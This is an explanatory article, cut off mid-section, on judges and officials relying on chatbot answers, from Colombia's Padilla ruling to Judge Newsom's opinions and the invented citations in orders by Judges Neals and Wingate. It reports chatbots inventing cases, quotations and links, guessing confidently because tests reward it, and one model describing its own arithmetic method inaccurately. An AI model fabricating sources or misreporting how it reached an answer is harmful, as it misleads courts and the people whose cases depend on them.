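# Chatbot answers cited as authority in courts, legislatures and government

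## What does it mean to treat a chatbot's answer as an authority?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, is a conversational product built on a large language model. Developers train the model on text to produce likely continuations, then tune it to answer requests. Since 2023, judges, police forces, government agencies and lawmakers have used chatbot answers in their official work. Some have openly quoted an answer as a reason for a ruling. Others have unknowingly relied on court cases that a chatbot made up.

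Much official use of chatbots is harmless. A clerk who has a chatbot shorten an email relies on it only for wording. Problems start when an official accepts a claim because a chatbot produced it, which is roughly what legal theorists mean by treating something as an authority. *Authority and Authorities* (Schauer, 2008) gives the standard account, in which an authority supplies a reason that depends on its source rather than its content. A child who does her homework because her parent said so acts on such a reason, while someone who eats spinach because it is healthy does not. Similarly, lower courts must follow higher courts' rulings even when they think them unwise. Law relies on sources in this way far more than science does, as Schauer points out, and lawyers even call the things they cite "authorities".

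Relying on a source without working the matter out yourself is often sensible, since nobody has time to work everything out. Officials defer too much when they give an answer more weight than its reliability justifies, or more than their duty to decide for themselves allows. They need to know where the answer came from to judge its reliability.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the answer so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the senior judges of England and Wales say that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination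 of words is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

A chatbot produces text one word at a time, but this doesn't mean it is only autocomplete and bound to make things up, as people sometimes conclude. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They trace hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or has no source, to two other causes.

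One cause of false answers arises in the first stage of training, when the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears once or never in the text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from 364 plausible wrong ones. Mathematically, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones, subject to some correction terms. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

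Later training does, to some extent, teach the model to reply "I don't know". But developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better, on average, than leaving the question blank. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for answering "I don't know". They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

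Invented publications are harder to explain, and they matter more to courts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason why the first stage of training should produce false references, because books and articles tend to appear in the text more than once. So fake citations are not an unavoidable by-product of the technology, though an obscure ruling may appear too rarely for this reasoning to apply. Part of the explanation may be the way models decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in one version of Claude that is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks information. A familiar name suppresses the circuit. This can happen even when the model has no facts about the name, and it then produces a plausible invention. A familiar-sounding case name could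 probably cause the same error, although Anthropic's example concerned people.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the academic references that LLMs invent as correctly formatted, suited to their context and almost indistinguishable from real ones until somebody looks them up.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary partly by design. The software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, a step known as sampling, so two runs can diverge early and produce very different answers. Engineers can switch this randomness off by always taking the most likely token, but answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order changes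 with the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. The answer a judge receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so makes the software somewhat slower.

On close legal questions, a chatbot can change sides when asked the same question again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 disputes from US federal appeals on which the judges had split and asked three models to decide each one 20 times, with randomness turned off. Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models date from 2024, and the questions were chosen to be hard. A legal expert also read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them;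 the answers weighed the arguments differently. This finding will probably last longer than the percentages. An official who asks once sees one well-argued answer, with no sign that the next might have gone the other way.

Newer products still give varying answers. In July 2026, *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from two countries. Two answers to the same question on the same product named a different first item 32% of the time, and switching products changed the answer more than asking again did. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. The study measured only agreement, so either list might be fine. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) tested a task closer to government work,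 having models sort customer comments into themes. With Claude Fable 5, the steadiest model to qualify, more than half of the themes changed between runs on 100 comments, and nearly three quarters on 5,000. The paper promotes its own steadier method, but its results would still give an agency summarising a public consultation reason to worry.

A chatbot can change while keeping the same name, too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which promotes a rival tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on one set of rules in March 2026 and 98.5% in April. A test of a chatbot in one month may therefore not describe the chatbot an official consults in the next.

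Even a chatbot that defined a word the same way every time would not necessarily be an authority on its meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), on the use of models to find the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts, repeats a distinction from earlier work between a reliability gap and an epistemic gap. A reliability gap exists when the answers are inconsistent, and an epistemic gap exists when they are consistent but don't measure how people use the word.

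### What a connection to search adds

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software gives the retrieved text to the model, which composes an answer from it, usually with links. This helps with recent events and gives the official links to open, but it does not turn the chatbot into an index. Daniel Ho of Stanford, in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), calls it a "mistaken assumption" that ChatGPT or Claude is "a lookup engine for American English", and adds that nobody has documented how such systems handle new rulings that change the precedents.

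Chatbots can also invent the links they cite. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten mostly older systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed. For some models every dead link looked invented, while for others many had once been real pages, which suggests that those systems had at least retrieved something. Three newer models cut their dead links to under 1% when given a link-checking tool, so this defect can largely be fixed.

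A live link, however, shows only that a page exists. The page may be about something else, or even contradict the sentence that cites it. Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive for chatbots to guess, and that incentive remains when a search finds nothing useful.

### The authorities that public bodies already recognise

Public bodies defer to other sources all the time, and each of those sources comes with ways to catch its mistakes.

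Binding law is the strongest case of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates two kinds of authority a court decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the judges made it give good reason to think it is correct. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law what it is, so that lower courts must follow it even if it was wrong. A rule that makes errors binding needs remedies, and the common law has several. The losing side can often appeal, a court with the power to overrule the decision can do so, and a later court can distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts.

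Persuasive law, such as a foreign judgment or a respected textbook, does not bind a court. On the usual account, a court follows it only if its reasoning is convincing. Schauer doubts that the distinction is so clear, with some reason, since a judge who cites a famous foreign court is usually relying on its standing as well as its arguments. Other sources carry weight because they are open to challenge. Opponents can question a witness and bring evidence against her. An expert has to give a name and qualifications and explain the method behind an opinion, usually to someone paid to find its weak points. A statistics office cannot be cross-examined in that way, but it publishes its methods and revises its figures when they prove wrong.

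| Source | Who answers for it | What others can examine | How an error comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Named judges or a legislature | Published text and, from courts, reasons | Appeal, overruling, amendment |
| Persuasive law | A named court or author | Published reasoning | Criticism; courts may decline to follow it |
| Tested evidence | A witness, or whoever produces a document | Testimony, origin of the document | Cross-examination, contrary evidence |
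| Expert testimony | A named, qualified person | Method, data, assumptions | Cross-examination, a rival expert |
| Official statistics | A public office | Published method and margins of error | Outside scrutiny, revision |
| A chatbot's answer | Nobody, until an official adopts it | The text, and any links | Only a check that somebody chooses to make |

A chatbot can appear to offer more than the last row shows. A company is responsible for the product, but no one there wrote or approved the particular sentence an official reads. The chatbot's general method is public, but how it reached a particular answer mostly is not. Anyone can cross-examine it by asking how it reached an answer, but the reply is newly generated text and doesn't necessarily describe what happened. When Anthropic examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59, it found two calculations running in parallel, one for the approximate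 sum and one for the last digit. When asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools.

Chatbot answers may still deserve belief. People can't cross-examine a thermometer either, but they trust it because someone has tested it. A chatbot could likewise have theoretical authority on a given type of question if it did well enough in tests on questions of that type. Whether any chatbot has this authority depends on its measured error rates. Accuracy alone cannot give a chatbot practical authority, however, because its answer cannot make the law unless the law gives it that power.

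### Five grades of reliance

How much this matters depends on how much of the official's own work the answer replaces. In order from least work replaced to most, a chatbot can polish text, find sources, supply a fact, supply an opinion, or settle the decision. One invented example illustrates all five uses. A planning officer who has the power to decide an application for three houses beside a river asks a chatbot about flood risk.

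She might use the chatbot only to polish text. Suppose she has studied the flood map, written a paragraph about it and asked the chatbot to shorten it. She wrote that the access road is under water "in most winters", but the chatbot changed this to "in some winters". She can catch the mistake by comparing the two versions, because she knows what she meant.

If she uses the chatbot to find sources, she asks which documents cover that stretch of river. The answer lists the official flood map, a council drainage study and a 2021 survey that doesn't exist. She discovers that the survey is fake when she tries to open it. If the chatbot had instead listed a real survey of the wrong river, she would notice the mistake only when she read it.

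Errors can start to spread when a chatbot is used to supply facts. Suppose a council officer asks one for the yearly chance of a flood at a site, and it answers 1 in 200, while the official map gives 1 in 50. The answer looks plausible. Verification means checking it against a source that does not depend on the chatbot, which takes her two minutes with the map. If she skips the check and puts the figure in her report, the next person able to catch the error may be a drainage engineer or a neighbour who remembers a flood, and either would have to question a figure published under the council's name.

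When a chatbot gives an opinion, there is no easy way to check it. Suppose someone asks whether raised floors would make houses safe enough in a flood, and the chatbot says yes but overlooks that residents could not get out along a flooded road. A map doesn't show whether houses are "safe enough", so somebody competent has to redo the reasoning, ideally an engineer whom objectors can question. Asking the chatbot again might reveal the doubt by producing a different answer, but even ten matching answers could all overlook the road.

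When the chatbot settles the decision, an official asks it whether to grant permission and adopts its answer, including the reasons. No check remains inside the office, so an error surfaces in a court challenge or in the next flood. If the official presents the reasons as her own, a reviewing court may not know what to look for. This is much of the argument for disclosure, which means telling the parties or the public that an official used a chatbot and for what purpose.

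People move between grades without noticing. An officer who asks for sources and then copies the summary beneath the link, for example, has let the chatbot supply a fact. Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary becomes cautious at about this point. It accepts chatbots for summaries, emails and presentations, and as a reminder of material a judge would recognise as correct. It advises against using them for legal analysis or to research what the judge cannot verify. Even a low grade of use can do real damage if the chatbot misplaces a "not" while polishing a sentence. The grades differ in who does the thinking, and therefore in who can notice a mistake.

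### Three faults that reports often merge

News of an official "caught using ChatGPT" can describe any of three failings. The answer may have been false, the official may have failed to check it, or the official may have had a duty to decide the question personally.

In the flood example, each of these problems can occur without the others. If the chatbot gives the correct figure, 1 in 50, and the officer copies it without checking, no harm follows, but she has been careless, and the same habit would let a wrong figure through. If it gives 1 in 200 and she corrects it from the map, the answer was false but she did nothing wrong. Finally, suppose she verifies every fact, all of them are right, and she then grants permission because the chatbot recommended it. Her file contains no errors, but she has not given the applicant and the neighbours the judgment they were entitled to from her.

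That last fault is much older than chatbots. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a hard child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench in 2007. A coin toss cannot be false, and there is nothing in it to verify. A more accurate chatbot would give fewer false answers, and stricter checking would catch more of those that remain, but neither would correct the fault in Shull's decision.

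Where the personal duty begins depends on the law governing each office, and the duty still allows for help. A planning officer may take an engineer's advice, and a judge may use a clerk's research. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary limits that help for judges in England and Wales by saying they must always read the underlying documents, and it holds them personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name.

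## Which judges have quoted chatbots in their rulings, and on what grounds?

Some judges have deliberately quoted a chatbot in a ruling, printing both the question and the answer. Their cases are easier to study than those of judges who unknowingly repeated a chatbot's fabrications, because readers can see what the judge asked and roughly how much the answer mattered. In the best-documented cases, from Colombia and the United States, the answers mattered less than one might expect. A judge in Cartagena added a chatbot's answers to a decision he said he had already made, and the American judges quoted theirs in a footnote or in separate, non-binding opinions.

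### Four questions in Cartagena

On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, the First Labour Circuit Judge of Cartagena according to the Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Relatoria Analisis de la sentencia T 323* (2025), decided an appeal about an autistic boy's health care. The boy's mother, who had no steady job, had brought a *tutela*, Colombia's fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, to make his health insurer waive its fees for his therapies and pay for his transport. A municipal judge granted both requests, and the insurer appealed. Padilla upheld the order because the fees kept the boy from care and the insurer had not shown that his mother could afford to pay.

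Padilla then announced that he would use artificial intelligence to extend his arguments, and quoted in the judgment four questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court later reviewed the case, and its ruling, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, reproduces the exchange. Padilla asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a tutela in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT's answers supported him on all four points, with some hedging on the second and third.

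The answers provided little legal support. For the exemption, ChatGPT cited Law 1753 of 2015, whereas the Constitutional Court later relied on two other statutes and a decree. Its answer about earlier rulings stated that favourable decisions existed but named none, so readers could not look them up. Padilla had written that he used the tool to save drafting time, after corroborating its answers. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* reports that he told Blu Radio such software could help judges write, but that the aim was not to replace them.

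The Constitutional Court at first declined the case, then took it after two of its own judges and the national ombudsman's office urged it to. It took a statement from Padilla, sought the views of universities, civil society groups and OpenAI, and in March 2024 ran its own session with ChatGPT to compare the results. In August 2024 it found that Padilla had not violated due process. His judgment had set out his position, the constitutional provisions and the closest precedent, and resolved the case, before it turned to ChatGPT. The court concluded that the chatbot had not taken over the judge's function. It faulted him on transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the family's privacy by not entering any personal details.

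The order of events matters a lot here, and the order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of it. Judges write their reasons after thinking about the case, so a judge could easily quote a chatbot near the end even after consulting it first. The court also had Padilla's own statement, which is easy to believe because a municipal judge had already reached much the same result on ordinary grounds. The test would be difficult to apply in a harder case with no earlier ruling for comparison.

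The Constitutional Court told judicial staff to follow twelve principles when they use such tools: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no substitution for human reasoning, seriousness and verification, risk prevention, equality and fairness, human control, ethical regulation, adherence to good practices and shared standards, continuous monitoring and adaptation, and suitability. It left the details to the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which had four months to publish guidance. In September the council sent the ruling to judicial staff across the country with *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024). The lower courts had ordered transport for the boy only to his therapy sessions, and the Constitutional Court extended it to every trip his treatment required.

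### "Landscaping"

In the United States, the best-known experiments concern ordinary meaning, which is what a word in a law or contract means to a typical speaker. Many American judges start from ordinary meaning when they read a legal text, and some treat it as decisive.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that an insurer did not have to defend James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, against a lawsuit over an in-ground trampoline he had installed in a family's back garden. The lawsuit was brought by the father of a girl who fell and struck her face on the wooden board around the trampoline. Snell's policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping", but the court didn't have to decide what that word means, because Snell had answered "No" on his insurance application when asked whether he installed recreational or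 playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom joined that opinion and wrote a separate one about the hours he had spent trying to define "landscaping" before the question turned out not to matter. Dictionaries had frustrated him because requiring natural improvements would exclude walkways and accent lights, while requiring a better appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's project didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why, and he distrusted a decision based on a feeling.

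Half in jest, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer matched his own sense of the word. It covered changes made "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and listed paths, fences and water features alongside plants. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, while Google's Bard answered that it depends on how broadly one defines the word and is a matter of opinion. Newsom concluded that Snell's work "just might be" landscaping. The answers, if anything, favoured Snell, but he lost the case.

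Newsom came to think his second question was probably a mistake. In his view, a chatbot is most useful when a judge consults it like a dictionary, to learn what a word generally means, and then decides how that meaning applies to the case.

### "Physically restrained"

Judge Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the trial judge increased his sentence under a guideline for robbers who have "physically restrained" a victim. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld the increase because its precedents required it to. Newsom and Judge Rosenbaum agreed that the precedents were binding but thought them wrong, since nobody had touched, tied up or locked in the cashier. Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that read the guideline narrowly, as she did, and four others that read it broadly.

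Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately and combined the definitions. Newsom thought this worked well enough here but not for phrases such as "white noise", and he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined "physically restrained" as a phrase. He asked ChatGPT and then Claude, and both described restraint by physical force or some device. When he asked Claude the same question again, the answer was slightly different, which he admits "rocked me back on my heels".

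On 9 August 2024, Newsom asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found that they all defined restraint as requiring tangible force, applied by a body or an object. A clerk also queried OpenAI's model with its randomness setting at zero and got much the same definition. The variation ultimately encouraged Newsom, who reasoned that people asked on the street would also word their definitions differently but agree on the basic meaning.

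The comparison with people in the street doesn't really work. Newsom himself attributes the variation to the model's randomness setting, which has no effect on how much English speakers agree with each other. Ten answers from Claude show how much its output varies at one setting, so a judge can't use them to estimate how many people would use the phrase differently.

The answers also differed in substance. At least one of Claude's ten listed blocking someone's path, which needs no contact or device, as a form of restraint. That is close to the question in dispute. Rosenbaum describes a First Circuit case that applied the increase to robbers who pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path. The models agreed on handcuffs, straps and holding someone down, which nobody in the case disputed. Newsom's question didn't mention guns, so he had to draw the conclusion about a pointed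 gun himself.

### A dog in a hot car

The following February, three judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals argued in *Ross v. United States* (2025) over whether a chatbot's answer can show that something is common knowledge. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a day that reached 98°F (37°C). The car was in the shade with all four windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty, and the government defended the conviction by arguing that it is common knowledge that a dog would suffer in those conditions. The majority reversed the conviction. The prosecution hadn't established the temperature inside the car, and an animal control officer had testified that the dog looked fine.

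Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. To explore what counts as common knowledge, he asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes in such heat with the windows down a few inches, and it confidently answered yes, according to LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025). He noted that ChatGPT distinguished this from leaving a dog outside on a cold day, and argued that a judge or jury could apply similar common sense, according to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025). His question didn't mention the shade or the dog's apparent good health, both of which mattered to the majority.

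The D.C. Court of Appeals majority answered him by testing ChatGPT itself. In an earlier case, the court had held that a jury could not simply infer that a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000, even though the car ran and looked decent. The majority asked ChatGPT what such a car would have been worth, and it answered $3,000 to $5,000 with similar confidence. The majority noted that the chatbot's analysis didn't match at least one of the court's decisions on whether evidence was sufficient.

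ChatGPT may well have been right about the Dodge. The majority's objection would still hold, because a criminal court must decide whether the prosecution has proved a fact with evidence, and even an obvious fact can go unproved. The majority held itself to a similar standard. It cited a government web page on how much trees cool the air and a kennel club's advice on dogs' coats, but declined to vouch for either because testing at trial might have debunked them. Deahl shared the majority's doubts about ChatGPT as a proxy for common knowledge. The third judge, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately on the technology's risks and benefits.

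### Do chatbots report how people talk?

Newsom has made the fullest case for consulting a chatbot about language. He wants judges to weigh its answer alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation, not adopt it mechanically. His main reason is that ordinary meaning depends on how ordinary people use words, and chatbots learn to predict words from an enormous amount of that usage. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, learned from more than 400 billion words, ranging by his account from novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. Chatbots also take context into account, so they can tell the bat in the attic from the one a baseball player swings.

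He concedes that this text leaves out speech that never reaches the internet, so it may underrepresent poorer and rural communities. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described the sled but not the woollen cap that many Southerners call by that name. Courts also generally look for the meaning a word had when a legal text was adopted, and he knew of no way to restrict a chatbot to the usage of 1787 or 1868.

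Daniel Ho told The Verge that treating chatbots as a lookup engine for American English "glosses over" how developers train and tune them. His objection applies even if the underlying text is perfect, because developers have adjusted what kind of answer a chatbot gives. A judge who searched real usage instead could count the sentences the search returned.

An experiment in *Prompting from the bench*, by Purushothama and colleagues, gives some idea of how much tuning can matter. It builds on a survey by Waldon and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 American native speakers of English judged 138 short insurance disputes, with about thirty people judging each. In one dispute, a satnav was damaged in a car accident and the policy covered "accessories". The experiment put the same disputes to 15 language models and asked whether the insurance applied, given how ordinary speakers would understand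 the key word. For several models, it tested both the version from the first stage of training and the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. The table shows in how many of the 138 disputes each version favoured coverage. Most of the people surveyed favoured coverage in 84 of the disputes.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 |
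| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo 7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |

After tuning, Llama 8B went from favouring most policyholders to rejecting every one, and Gemma moved sharply the other way. Tuning should have changed the answers little if they only reflected usage in the training text. The results therefore support Ho's point that the text a model learned from doesn't determine what it will answer, although these small models are far weaker than anything a judge would use today, and the figures come from a single wording of the question.

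Another difficulty is that the text a model draws on includes both everyday uses of words and writing about words, such as dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments over grammar. *Prompting from the bench* suggests that a model asked for a definition probably imitates the writing about words rather than surveying how people use them. This may have happened in *Snell*, where ChatGPT and Bard both defined landscaping as changing the "visible features of an area of land", a phrase that also appears in the Wikipedia definition Snell's lawyers had quoted in their brief. The match doesn't prove where the models got the phrase, but Newsom may have been reading a paraphrase of a source he already had.

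### Easy to ask, and easy to ask again

Newsom also argues that chatbots are easy to access. His queries cost nothing, while the online *Oxford English Dictionary* is behind a paywall, and anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot the same question. He thinks the method is more transparent than current practice, because judges seldom explain why they preferred one dictionary to another, whereas he published every question and answer so that others could check them.

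Publishing the exchange is an improvement, and it lets readers criticise Newsom's experiments in this much detail. The experiments are harder to repeat, because Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini by the time the *Snell* opinion came out.

Asking a chatbot takes little effort, so it is also easy to keep asking until a helpful answer turns up. The more the answers change with the wording, the more serious this problem is. Purushothama and colleagues asked about each of their 138 disputes in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no?" and another "no or yes?". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was covered, or offered two options and then swapped their order. A consistent model should reach the same conclusion every time, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

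The problem is probably less serious for a judge than that number suggests. Some of the wordings were convoluted, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, and those confuse people too. Four of the nine wordings produced two thirds of the stray answers, although even without them the models were unanimous only a third of the time. Several models seemed to take little account of the details of the disputes, and three gave the same answer to all 138 when asked the simplest question. GPT-4, the only model in the study comparable to what Newsom used, was much more consistent, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes.

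*Prompting from the bench* also describes two related experiments. Jonathan Choi had a model generate 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the answers shifted considerably across various models. Waldon and colleagues subtly edited Newsom's questions about landscaping and physical restraint until the chatbot gave the opposite answer. Their result shows that a lawyer could reword a question to get the answer a client wants. It doesn't show how often a judge would choose such wording by accident, because they tested only two cases and were deliberately looking for wording that reversed the answer.

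Newsom anticipated some of this and recommended trying several wordings and models and reporting the full range of answers. He argued that chatbots are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge discloses everything, but readers can't tell from a published list of questions whether any were left out.

The problem of wording may also be shrinking. In a follow-up that *Prompting from the bench* summarises, Petersen and colleagues collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With reasoning mode on, the model's answers were relatively stable when the wording of the question changed, but they still didn't match people's judgments closely. Judges now have later models than GPT-5, which may do better on both counts.

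### How do dictionaries and judges compare?

The best defence of chatbots is that critics don't hold the alternatives to the same standard. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarises proponents as arguing that a model could come closer to how most people would read a text than a judge relying on a dictionary and intuition, and could leave less room to pick a convenient definition.

*Snell* gives this argument some support. One dictionary Newsom consulted defined landscaping in terms of changing the plant cover, which would hardly include a trampoline. Wikipedia's definition clearly would include one, since it covered any activity that changes how an area of land looks. If the case had depended on the word's meaning, the choice of reference work could have decided it, and the judge had no rule for making that choice. Dictionary editors also choose what to read and how to order a word's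 senses, and Newsom cites Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, two champions of ordinary meaning, who warned against using dictionaries uncritically. Newsom's own intuition, which he formed by looking at photographs, was no easier for anyone else to examine.

Methods of finding ordinary meaning should be compared by how often they get it wrong, and two studies give similar figures for GPT-4. In the insurance experiment, its answers tracked the survey better than any other model's, accounting for about 60% of the variation in how many people favoured coverage. With the cut-off that best fitted the survey, its answers predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. Some of its errors were odd. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden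 escape of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed, presumably because paint isn't water.

In the other study, Martínez asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and models questions drawn from real American cases about ordinary meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Judges and lawyers didn't always share the lay view either, and Martínez concluded that models can track the public's consensus at least as well as the court can. *Prompting from the bench* accepts that these results are compatible with its own but argues that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't reliably indicate when.

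If judges misjudge ordinary meaning about as often as chatbots, they can't reliably indicate when they are wrong either, so that objection on its own would count against them too. But their errors have different consequences. Judges make different mistakes from one another and publish their reasons, which is how the disagreement over "physically restrained" became public and why Rosenbaum could ask her court to reconsider. If many judges asked the same chatbot, they would tend to share its mistakes, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

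A chatbot may also make speakers seem to agree more than they do. Waldon and colleagues found that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, predicted more consensus about the insurance disputes in their study than people showed, although giving it a few worked examples reduced the problem. This matters because parties rarely litigate over a word that everyone understands the same way.

A more direct method would be to survey ordinary speakers. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling a hundred of them might be the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning. Newsom finds surveys interesting but "wildly impractical", since judges and lawyers lack the time and money. That may be too pessimistic when a case depends on the meaning of one word. Waldon and colleagues recruited participants online and collected about thirty judgments on each of 138 disputes, so one more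 dispute would not be a large undertaking. The parties would still fight over how to phrase the question, as they would with a chatbot, but the answers would at least come from the speakers whose usage is at issue.

Judges might still use chatbots more modestly, through what Waldon and colleagues call "dialectical AI", which doesn't depend on the system having good judgment. Bard's reply in *Snell* suggests how a chatbot could help without being right. Newsom called the reply equivocal and left the details to an appendix, but it gave a broad definition of landscaping that included the trampoline and a narrow one that excluded it. A judge who read it would have known that they still had to choose between the two definitions.

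## How have invented cases and quotations got into court orders?

Padilla and Newsom quoted their chatbots openly, but other judges have signed orders containing nonexistent cases and invented quotations with no warning to the reader. The false material has come either from a member of the judge's staff who used a chatbot for research or drafting, or from a lawyer who drafted an order relying on nonexistent cases, which the judge then signed. Staff use is unusually well documented because two American federal judges described in letters what had happened in their chambers.

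### An intern's research in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. Three weeks later the company's lawyers told him by letter that his opinion contained errors. Grassley (2025), writing to Neals as chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also quoted court decisions that did not contain the quoted words, and said judges had refused to dismiss other lawsuits when they had dismissed them.

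The lawsuit concerned what the company had told the public, so an invented quotation was close to invented evidence. The misreported outcomes also made earlier rulings seem to support Neals's conclusion more than they did.

The lawyers' letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In August he issued a corrected one, again refusing to dismiss the suit.

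In his letter of explanation, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a check with citation software. This early draft reached the docket, the court's official file, without that review.

### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

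On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors in his order. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants who had not been sued. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and three other things, but the quoted words are not in the law. It stated without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes, and it cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

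Wingate (2025) explained in an October letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out without the usual review. A summary of the docket shouldn't contain plaintiffs who aren't on it, so either the clerk used Perplexity for more than the letter describes, or Perplexity added invented details to its summary and nobody compared the result with the file.

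Both letters deserve some caution as evidence. The judges wrote them a day apart to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and several sentences are nearly identical, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". Neither judge wrote under oath, and neither explained who had docketed the draft or how.

Wingate's account also leaves out an error in his replacement order, which still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation that same July, as Robinson (2026) notes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, but Wingate didn't mention it in his letter three months later. His explanation, that a draft was posted instead of the final order, can't explain why the version that replaced the draft cited a nonexistent case.

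### Why Grassley wanted the originals back on the docket

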